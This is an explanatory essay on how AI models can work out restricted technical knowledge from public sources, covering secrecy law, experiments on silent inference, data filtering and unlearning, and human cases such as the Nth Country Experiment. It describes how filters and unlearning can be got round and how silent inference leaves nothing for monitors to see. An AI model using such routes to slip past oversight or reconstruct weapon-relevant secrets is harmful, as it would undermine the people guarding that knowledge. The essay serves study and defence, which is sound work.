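# When AI Systems Independently Work Out Restricted Technical Knowledge from Public Sources

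## What counts as restricted knowledge, and how a model can come to state it

Restricted knowledge is technical information that a government or a profession keeps out of general circulation. Governments do this through classification, which makes information officially secret, and export control, which limits which foreign people and places may receive it. Scientists and engineers do it by convention, agreeing not to publish certain results. Rederivation is when a person or an AI model works out restricted knowledge from public material alone, which is sometimes possible.

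Secrecy rules mostly assume that a secret gets out through someone who had it. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009 and which governs ordinary classification in the United States, is based on that assumption. The order's text, on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page, defines an unauthorized disclosure as a communication or physical transfer of classified information to someone with no right to receive it. Its sanctions likewise apply to government officers and employees, and to the contractors, licensees and grantees who work with them. When a model works out a secret from public sources, nobody with a clearance has disclosed it and no file has been taken, so an investigator would find no leak.

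### Controls by origin and controls by content

Whether a rule covers rederived knowledge depends on what triggers the rule. Some rules restrict information because of where it came from, while others restrict it because of its subject, whoever produced it.

Ordinary classification controls information by its origin. Under Executive Order 13526, information must meet four conditions before it becomes classified. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The subject must be on a list of eight, which includes weapons systems, cryptology and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. And the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. The list covers most of what anyone would worry about a model working out,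 but the ownership condition excludes rederivation. The order's definition of "information" repeats that condition, covering only knowledge that the government owns, produces or controls. A private lab whose model independently works out the contents of a classified file has therefore not produced classified information under this order.

The rules change if the lab was working for the government. Under Obama's executive order on classification, contractors and grantees who originate something they believe needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. So the same output from the same model could fall inside or outside the order depending on who commissioned the work.

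Rederiving information also doesn't change the classification of the government's own copy. Under the order, information stops being classified when an official declassifies it, or automatically at a preset date, event or time limit. Even a leak of identical information does not automatically declassify it. The same figure can therefore be classified in an agency's files and unclassified on a lab's server, and an official who confirmed the lab's figure could be disclosing classified information even though the lab had not.

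The Atomic Energy Act controls a category of information called Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines by subject. It covers atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that can fuel a bomb or a reactor), and the use of that material to produce energy. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that information can fall into this category without any official acting and without the government owning it, so a private person could originate Restricted Data and then lack the clearance to keep it. This is called the born-secret doctrine. The National Academies' *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) presents it as the department's interpretation of the statute, and its scope is disputed.

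Export rules also classify information by its content. The two main American sets are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for items with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for defence articles. The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that both control information according to what it is necessary for, such as developing or producing a controlled item, regardless of whether an engineer wrote it or a model generated it.

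Professional norms have no legal force and depend on expected harm. They address information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. In 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists in the United States followed such a norm when they withheld papers on nuclear fission, although the government committee concerned had no interest in controlling them. One of the papers reported a measurement that mattered for reactor design. Withholding it worked because German physicists got the measurement wrong when they made it themselves. Quist thinks their programme might have gone differently had they seen the American result.

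### Language models, agents and open weights

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers make one by running an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through a neural network, which is a web of simple connected processing units. This text is called the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. Each time the network predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections. These strengths are called weights, or parameters, and the developer keeps and runs them after training.

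A model can reproduce passages of its training data word for word, even though its weights are not an archive of that data. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, cite an estimate that at least 0.1% of the samples researchers drew from GPT-2, a small model by present standards, were verbatim copies of training text.

Two later developments, reasoning systems and agents, matter for secrecy. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which lets them solve problems they would otherwise get wrong. Agents are models connected to tools, such as a web browser and a memory, with software that lets them plan and carry out a task over many steps. An agent can therefore use information that was not in its training data, such as a document published this morning.

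Developers also differ in how they release a model. With a closed model, users send their questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can log the traffic, block an answer or withdraw the service. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out.

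### Recall, aggregation and derivation

Suppose a government keeps the length of a bridge secret. The bridge is 800 metres long, and a model states this correctly. The model could have arrived at this figure in three ways.

*Recall* means repeating a fact that a source stated outright. For example, someone leaks an engineering drawing marked "800 m". The drawing ends up in the training data, or an agent finds it online, and the model repeats the figure.

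*Aggregation* joins separate public facts into a whole that appears in no single source. One public document gives the length of the bridge east of its central pier as 420 metres, and another gives the length west of it as 380 metres. The model adds them to get the full length, 800 metres, without relying on a leaked drawing.

*Derivation* reaches, by reasoning or calculation, a result that no set of sources states, even in pieces. No document gives the length of the bridge or of any part of it. But a train travelling at a steady 20 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cross, timed from the moment its front reaches one end to the moment its front reaches the other. Distance is speed multiplied by time:

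20 m/s × 40 s = 800 m

Aggregation can involve calculation, such as adding 420 to 380. It differs from derivation because it combines pieces of the answer, such as the two part-lengths, rather than inferring the answer from evidence, such as the speed and the time. Real cases will often mix the routes. An agent might find the length of one part of the bridge in a document, work out the other part from a timing, and take the speed of the train from its training data.

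Aggregation and derivation count as rederivation provided that every input was public, but recall from the leaked drawing does not, because the drawing is itself a restricted source. The Law Reform Institute's article in Just Security draws much the same lines for export control, between a model that reproduces public data, one that synthesises dispersed information, and one that extrapolates beyond it. Weidinger and colleagues, then at DeepMind, made an earlier and coarser distinction in 2021 between a model that leaks its training data and one that correctly infers something sensitive. They warned that future models might triangulate data to reveal a military strategy or a business secret, but they classed this as an anticipated risk and their example was invented.

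### Why the route matters

The three routes do the same damage to whoever wanted the bridge's length kept secret. Weidinger and colleagues argue that in privacy, too, a leaked fact and an inferred one may feel the same to the person exposed, but their root causes are entirely different, and a remedy has to start from the cause. Establishing what happened also requires looking beyond the output, because any of the three routes could have produced "800 m".

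Recall is the easiest route to prove, because an investigator needs only to find the statement in the training data or among the pages that an agent opened. It is also the hardest to rule out. An agent's browsing log makes it simple to check the pages, but outsiders usually can't search the training data because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers disclose little and unevenly about what they train on. Failure to find the statement is then weak evidence that it was never there. Recall should also be suspected first. Weidinger and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which a question-answering model's score fell from 44.7 to 22.0 when researchers removed from its test every question that it could have answered by copying an answer from its training set.

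Investigators who cannot see the training data can vary the question instead, but rewording it detects only near-exact recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as near-exact reproduction of text the model has met before, which tends to fail when the wording changes much. A model may also be able to state a fact in response to many phrasings of a question. For the purposes of secrecy, that is still recall, because some source stated the fact and the model repeated it.

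Changing the facts is a better test. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses it on school mathematics problems that models sometimes answered correctly with no written reasoning. If a small edit changes a problem's meaning, a model that is reasoning should change its answer, while one that has memorized the solution should tend to repeat the old one. In the bridge example, an investigator would tell the model that the train took 50 seconds. An answer of 1,000 metres would suggest calculation, and 800 would suggest memory. But a correct new answer shows only that the model can do the calculation, not that it did so earlier, when it may also have had access to the leaked figure.

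To establish aggregation, the investigator has to produce both public documents and make a reasonable search for any third one that gives the whole. To establish derivation, the investigator needs more: public inputs, a chain of steps from them that another person can check, and some reason to believe that no source states the result. The answer can still be wrong when the steps are valid. If the train slowed halfway across, the calculated length will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The German physicists of 1940 were competent and had a sound aim, but they still got the wrong number. Often only someone who already knows the secret can tell a successful derivation from a plausible failure.

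The remedies differ just as much. To prevent recall, a developer can delete the drawing before training, or use training methods that limit how much any single document can influence the model. For an agent, this helps only if someone also takes the drawing off the internet. Aggregation involves no secret document to delete. Withdrawing either public document would prevent the calculation, but the people who published them were entitled to do so, and an official request to take one down would hint at what it helps to reveal. Derivation leaves even less to remove, because it relies on train speeds and multiplication, which nobody is going to suppress. The remaining option is to control the answer. Weidinger and colleagues suggest preventing a model from making certain types of inference, and a developer can also filter outputs or restrict who has access. However, a filter that blocks this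 calculation will also block a good deal of ordinary physics homework.

A developer loses most of those controls when it releases a model's weights. According to Tse and colleagues, it can no longer see how people use the model, users can remove the safeguards through further training, and later fixes reach only those who choose to install them. They add that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. For those actors, it makes a large practical difference whether the model recalls restricted information or works it out. If the developer deleted the drawing before training, every downloaded copy lacks it but can still multiply 20 by 40.

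## How models infer facts that no source gave them

Researchers can rule out recall by inventing a harmless secret, such as a code name for a city, and controlling every example that relates to it. If no example states the secret but the model does, the model must have inferred it.

### Naming a hidden city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that had been deleted from its training data by using the hints that remained. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on examples that each gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place with a code name such as "City 50337". They never told the model that City 50337 was Paris. Other code names stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby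 city wouldn't reveal the answer, and added small errors to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures the model had memorized.

The model was trained on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, which gave the city's distances from known cities but never identified it. Distances from three known cities are generally enough to fix a point on the globe, so the model could derive which city it was. After training, it named the right city 56% of the time on average, without the examples in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which food people eat in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

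The researchers set four other tasks on the same plan.

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from known cities | Which city each code name stood for | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | The formula for each function | Defined most of the simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
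| Coins | Results of coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% one |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two functions, mixed together and unnamed | Which two functions they were | Poor, though above the baseline |

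The function results are hard to explain by memorization, since models did well even on formulas as unusual as x + 883. Models did poorly on the mixture task, perhaps because they had no name, like "City 50337", to link their conclusion to. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

"Connecting the Dots" also tested GPT-3.5 with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, and the model did worse. That suggests the inference happened during training, before anyone asked a question. If so, an investigator would find no record of the step in a browsing log or chain of thought, because the model never wrote it down.

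Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge in practice. Each of their datasets concerned one narrow question, whereas real evidence is scattered among millions of irrelevant documents, which makes the task more complex.

### Follow-ups on newer models

Owain Evans, who worked on the city experiment, calls this ability out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires nontrivial reasoning when the steps do not appear in the model's context window.

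Later experiments have had mixed results. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. When training could adjust every layer of the network, the model almost never identified the city or the function. When training could adjust only a single layer, the model could describe the function 3x + 2 and had some success identifying Tokyo.

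Researchers also looked inside the model and found a simpler mechanism than the word "reasoning" suggests. Training had mostly added one fixed adjustment to the network's internal activity, which pushed it towards a concept it already had. On this account, training makes the model treat "City 50337" as Paris because that adjustment gives the best predictions of the distances, not because the model calculates which city fits them.

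If that is right, the city experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that models can infer secrets. The model already contained information about Paris, including its food and its country, but it may not contain a classified measurement. Some secrets, though, are a choice among well-known options, and a small push toward the right option might be enough for a model to infer those.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, after training on descriptions of three invented chatbots, could name a chatbot from samples of its replies. The descriptions gave each chatbot a distinct behaviour: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o recognised Pangolin but struggled with the other two, and showing it Axolotl's replies made it less likely to say "Axolotl". *Out-of-Context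 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues) tested simpler relations, such as a < b and b < c, that appeared only in the model's training data, and found that performance changed with the complexity of the question.

Separate tests measure aggregation by having a model combine two or more facts and answer immediately. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent (no-CoT) Reasoning*, gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but the model must answer without writing down "86". Greenblatt found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly.

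Some of that success may not be aggregation, because a model that answers a two-step question about the real world may be relying on a page that mentions both facts together. Balesni and colleagues (2024) give this warning in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, for which they trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts that the models could not have seen before. The models failed to combine two invented facts that they had learned separately. They succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one was a real fact that the model already knew.

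Models trained from scratch gave similar results. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), reached about 50% accuracy on a very simple two-step question about birth years. They lost most of their advantage over guessing when the question came with 500 tokens of other text.

These limits apply to a model that must answer immediately. A reasoning system can write "86" and then look for the element, and an agent can search for a missing fact, so current systems can combine facts without doing it silently. Silent inference matters because it leaves no written steps or searches for anyone to monitor.

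### What filtering training data does and does not remove

A developer who wants a model not to know something can use filtering, which deletes the relevant documents before training, or unlearning, which tries to suppress the knowledge afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of filtering, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models.

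Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers removed documents on areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses. They first checked the documents against a list of keywords and kept those with fewer than two of the listed terms, which were more than 90% of the total. The stronger version of the filter removed all the rest. The weaker version rechecked some of them, in the last stage of training, with a small classifier trained on documents labelled by experts. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

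The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice biology test whose questions are related to dangerous work but harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a harder version in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general abilities had barely changed.

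The filtered models still resisted relearning the removed material when the researchers retrained them on about 300 million tokens of similar text. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for restricted knowledge. It combined filtering with steps during training that pushed the model away from the unwanted material. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

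Filtering therefore works well against recall, provided that the filter finds the documents, which is hard. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Unwanted text also often sits inside harmless documents, such as a French quotation on an English page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an early language model that could produce basic French, although its training data seemed to contain none. A model that appears to have inferred a restricted fact may therefore have recalled it from text that the filter missed.

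A filter that removes a fact leaves the evidence for it in place, so a model may still recover the fact through aggregation or derivation. For example, if a model has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but retains the fact that her husband is Wyatt's father, it can make a good guess that Wyatt is her child. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses invented families like this one, and counts a fact as removed only when the model can no longer deduce it from what remains. The developer therefore has to remove some of the supporting facts too, and there may be more than one set that would work. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) sets the same standard and works backwards from the unwanted fact to choose which supporting facts to remove. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) describes a test that removes a known result and everything that leads directly to it,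 then checks whether the model can derive the result again.

Deleting the facts from which a model could infer restricted knowledge would also remove facts it needs for permitted uses. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), then at Google DeepMind, illustrate this in *UnUnlearning* with a developer who deletes every mention of tigers so that a model can't discuss them. The model still needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to discuss zebras, and it needs to know about cats to discuss cats. If a user's prompt describes a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can therefore reason about tigers again. The researchers conclude that even perfect deletion can't stop knowledge from returning through a model's input, so developers also have to filter inputs and outputs.

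O'Brien and colleagues found the same limit in practice. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. An agent that can search the web may find the removed material and use it in the same way. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of chosen topics, helped with this problem, but no defence they tried withstood every attack. For closed models, they suggest that developers could take advantage of the limit by keeping sensitive material out of the model and in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions could read.

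They also point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous document, the user could have found it too, so the model provides little uplift (it adds little to what the person could already do). That is a fair reply when the document states the whole fact. It is much weaker when the documents hold only pieces or indirect evidence, because a user who finds them still has to work out the fact, which is the hard part.

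### A proof from a frontier model

The experiments with cities and chatbots used small puzzles whose answers the researchers already knew. In 2026 a model derived something that nobody knew.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the textbook method takes a number of steps that grows as *n*², so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. For *n* points, the number of steps in the textbook method grows as *n*³. After decades of attempts, nobody had lowered either exponent. Computer scientists came to assume that nobody could, and used the two assumptions, known as the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, to argue that many other problems were also hard.

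*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved both hypotheses false by showing that the exponents can be lowered to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Even these small reductions are enough, because the hypotheses ruled out any lower exponent. For a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*², and the new method has such large overheads that it is of no practical use in its present form.

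Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had given an internal research version open problems in the theory of cryptography, including a set of constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Asked to check and improve them, the model instead found a fast algorithm for the related problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. In September 2026 Anthropic showed the result to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and extended it and worked out further consequences. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed their paper in the same month.

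This is an unusually clear case of derivation, because there was no existing statement of the result to recall. The main ingredients were all public: an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and later papers showing how to convert one problem into another. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

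The result was never restricted knowledge, and mathematics is a favourable subject for a model because a proof can be checked on paper, without a laboratory. Two experts could read this one, and an Anthropic model later translated the main results into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A model can also test its own steps while working on a proof and discard those that fail. Much of cryptography has the same advantage, and AI labs found weaknesses there too in 2026.

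Most knowledge about weapons has to be tested by experiment, such as whether a material behaves as calculated or whether a process that works on paper also works in a factory. A model that reasons correctly from a bad measurement will reach a wrong conclusion, as the German physicists did in 1940, and its user may need a laboratory to discover the error. The 3SUM proof is strong evidence that models can derive new results from public material, but much weaker evidence that they could correctly work out how to build a weapon.

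### A drug-discovery model and known warfare agents

A documented case from chemistry is closer to weapons. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. The researchers were preparing a conference talk on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, and wanted to see whether the company's drug-discovery model could propose harmful molecules. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical warfare agents, including nerve agents that were absent from its training data.

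We can be more confident that the known agents were absent from this model's training data than we could be with a language model, because a dataset of molecules is far easier to search than a large part of the internet. The known agents are also the best evidence that the model had learned something real, since other people had established long before what those compounds do. The toxicity of the thousands of unfamiliar compounds had only been predicted, and such predictions can be badly wrong for molecules unlike those a model has learned from.

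Critics focused on this gap between a proposed compound and a weapon. Someone would still have to work out how to make the compound, obtain ingredients that governments control, handle it without being poisoned, and test whether it did what the model predicted. Urbina and colleagues made no compounds, chose not to investigate how anyone might make them, and did not publish the structures of the new molecules. They were still uneasy, because deleting the list would not erase the knowledge of how to produce it again.

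## People who rebuilt secret knowledge from open sources

Soon after Hiroshima, a group of physicists in Pennsylvania set out to learn from public material how the atomic bomb worked. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, published in Physics Today, recounts that they held seminars on prewar papers and on the US government's history of the Manhattan Project, which officials had trimmed for security. They held the seminars because none of them was an expert in the topics.

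Other people have since rebuilt secret or sensitive knowledge about weapons, infrastructure and codes. In a few cases, someone who knew the secret could check the outsiders' answer against it, which rarely happens with an AI model's answer.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts used the term "Nth country problem" for the question of who would be next. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American warheads, wanted to see how hard the design work would be for a newcomer, so it asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb without using classified information.

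The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published the fullest account. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their doctorates were in areas of physics far from weapons work. The laboratory wanted a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" yield, which it defined only as enough to give a small nation some influence in its foreign relations.

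The physicists could read only unclassified material. They could ask the laboratory's staff to run calculations and experiments that used open techniques, and they received the results but not the computer codes. All contact with the supervising committee was in writing because, as *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains, a raised eyebrow from someone who knew the answer could have given it away. Staff volunteered nothing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's reports on the project, compared them to a New Englander who truthfully tells a tourist that this road goes to Boston, but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

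All three physicists were supposed to avoid every classified document, but they still needed clearances for nuclear weapons design because whatever they worked out would be Restricted Data under the born-secret doctrine.

The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted their final report in December 1966. Dobson and colleagues put the total effort at about three person-years, almost half of which went into the report and other paperwork. The minimum effort would have been lower, since the physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They acknowledged that they could have submitted a design for the simpler type much sooner. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them a cake that read "Welcome to the Club" and the results of a hypothetical test.

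Writers disagree about whether the bomb would have worked. Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, concluded from interviews with Dobson and Selden that it would. Dobson remembered Frank telling them, after their last briefing at Livermore, that it would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". But Dobson was recalling this more than thirty years later. His account also fits poorly with the 1969 report, according to which the physicists received their test results in April 1967, before the briefings began.

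The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment*, thought it misleading to cite the project as proof that bombs are easy to design. He relied on a critique by two Livermore scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, fragments of which survive in the laboratory's 1967 summary. The laboratory had used codes the designers didn't have to calculate different values for two of their numbers, and Eby and Germain thought confidence in the predicted yield was "unwarranted". Wellerstein guessed that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. He also found nothing in the summary to suggest that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned.

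The 1969 report, which the Archive published in 2025, weakens that last point. In it Frank told officials that the experiment's success was unclassified, although almost any further detail was secret. A State Department notice of the time likewise called the design "workable". Frank had spent years designing warheads and knew the test results, so his judgement is good evidence. But he had also helped to run the project, and the public documents don't show how he defined success. He and the two critics could all have been right, since a bomb can explode with much less force than its designers predict. The public record supports at most the conclusion that the design would probably have produced a nuclear explosion of unknown size.

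The government treated the result as a secret. Dobson and Selden briefed only people with the right clearances at the CIA, the State Department and the weapons laboratories. In 1995, the Department of Energy released the 1967 summary with heavy cuts (Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). It withheld the whole bibliography, although every publication in it was unclassified. A list of the useful sources would have saved a later designer much of the searching.

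Reviewers also cut the details of what the physicists had called possible security leaks, some at the laboratory and others in the open literature. If a published source contained secret information, the physicists may have taken part of the design from it rather than working it out themselves. They also had a large advantage over the Manhattan Project's scientists because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb had gone off.

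### Two students design bombs

John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear bomb for a junior paper in 1976. He wanted to show that an average student could do it, and that governments therefore needed to guard plutonium more carefully. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him and promised to tell him nothing classified. Phillips used public and declassified documents and his own calculations, but he also telephoned companies under false pretences, so his sources were not all public. *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, an article by Lange in Princeton's alumni magazine, says that he guessed at one important part of the design.

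Dyson gave the paper an A. He later wrote that the design was so sketchy that it was meaningless to ask whether it would explode. He was frightened by how quickly a 20-year-old had gathered the information.

The historical evidence suggests that the government did not classify Phillips's paper. According to Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), the best scholarly source on the episode, Dyson took the paper out of circulation himself and the government never seized it. Lange describes Dyson and Phillips taking the story to the press and mentions no classification. However, Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute, and Time magazine reported that the government had to classify it. Time also reported that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips, while in other accounts someone from the Pakistani embassy asked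 for the paper and Phillips went to the FBI.

The born-secret doctrine may explain the confusion. If the paper contained Restricted Data, the doctrine would have made it secret as Phillips typed it. That would be a legal argument about the paper's status, though. Zhang and Henderson say the government decided to classify the paper, and their post cites no record of such a decision.

Dimitri Rotow, a Harvard undergraduate with little training in physics, drew up several bomb designs from public documents and testified about them to a Senate subcommittee in March 1978. His work gave senators a vivid example as they considered how to respond to terrorism, but the hearing couldn't establish whether any of the bombs would explode. Wellerstein notes that critics said of Rotow's designs, as they had of Phillips's, that nobody could have much confidence in them without test data.

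Rotow also showed that publicly available documents can contain secrets. In 1979, while doing research for the American Civil Liberties Union, he found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Someone who used such a report in good faith would have copied a secret while believing they were working from public sources.

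Outsiders with more training could not fully check this kind of work either. In *Born Secret* (1981), DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues recall reviewing Howard Morland's magazine article on the hydrogen bomb as physicists. They could spot errors but could not tell how closely his diagrams matched real warheads.

### Fibre-optic cables and the milk supply

As a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, Sean Gorman used material he found on the internet to map the fibre-optic cables that carry American data and link them to the businesses and industries that depended on them. Each fact was already public, but the combined map showed where a small amount of damage would do the most harm to the economy.

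The Washington Post reported on the dissertation in July 2003. It alarmed executives from the industries on the map, who were well placed to judge it because they knew where their own networks ran. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his job as White House cybersecurity adviser, told the paper that Gorman should hand the work in, get his grade and then burn it. Gorman had no clearance and the government did not own his data, so ordinary classification did not apply to his work. He and the university agreed to keep the detailed maps private and publish only general findings.

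Two years later a similar dispute reached a scientific journal. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had built a mathematical model to estimate how many people might be poisoned if terrorists put a toxin into the American milk supply, and which precautions would help most. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted their paper and planned to release it at the end of May 2005. Just before then, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, called the paper a road map for terrorists and asked the Academy to hold it back.

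The journal delayed the paper while Academy and government officials met, then published it about a month later. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, argued in an accompanying editorial that a terrorist could easily find the sensitive facts already, and that open discussion would help the people trying to protect the food supply. His argument was strongest for the individual facts, but the officials were also worried about the analysis Wein and Liu had built from them, which could not be found by searching the web. That analysis was uncertain, though, because it depended on several quantities they could only estimate.

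Gorman's map mainly combined existing information, whereas Wein and Liu also derived a result that their sources did not contain. The government had no obvious power to forbid publication in either case, so officials had to rely on persuasion, which worked on Gorman and his university but only briefly on the journal.

### Secrets that cryptographers discovered twice

Gorman and Phillips knew that they were approaching something sensitive. Some academic cryptographers reached government secrets without knowing that those secrets existed.

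For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key, which is needed to decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman announced the idea in 1976, together with a way for two strangers to agree on a shared key over an open line. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with the RSA system.

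Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already done all of this in secret. James Ellis showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a recent recruit, found a method essentially the same as RSA. Malcolm Williamson then found a version of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. GCHQ and the public inventors discovered the two methods in opposite orders, as one would expect if neither group was copying the other. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997. The public inventors did not know about it when they made and published their discoveries, although American officials did argue with academics in the 1970s about whether to publish cryptography at all.

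Differential cryptanalysis has a similar history. It is a way of attacking a cipher by studying how differences between messages affect their encrypted forms. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published it in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher IBM had designed in the 1970s with advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), resisted the attack surprisingly well. Small changes to the cipher's design made it much weaker.

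In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the cipher to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret to avoid revealing the technique, which stayed secret for about sixteen years. But they had to publish the cipher, so its structure was public evidence of what they knew.

Unlike the bomb designers, these cryptographers could check their own work. A mathematician can confirm that decrypting a message recovers the original and can test whether an attack on a cipher works better than guessing, so Biham and Shamir did not need the NSA to confirm their results.

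### Which human limits a model removes

All of these people found what they were looking for, or something close to it, but those who try to reconstruct a secret and fail seldom publish the attempt, so success looks more common than it is. Governments also have little reason to announce that a rediscovery was correct. We can conclude from these cases that rederivation is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

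A model most clearly reduces the time this work takes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes an interview in which Selden described his research as going to the library, looking up one subject after another and stumbling across useful publications. An AI agent can search this way far faster than three people can, and it can also write up the results. Gorman's work was largely finding and joining scattered records, which suits an agent even better.

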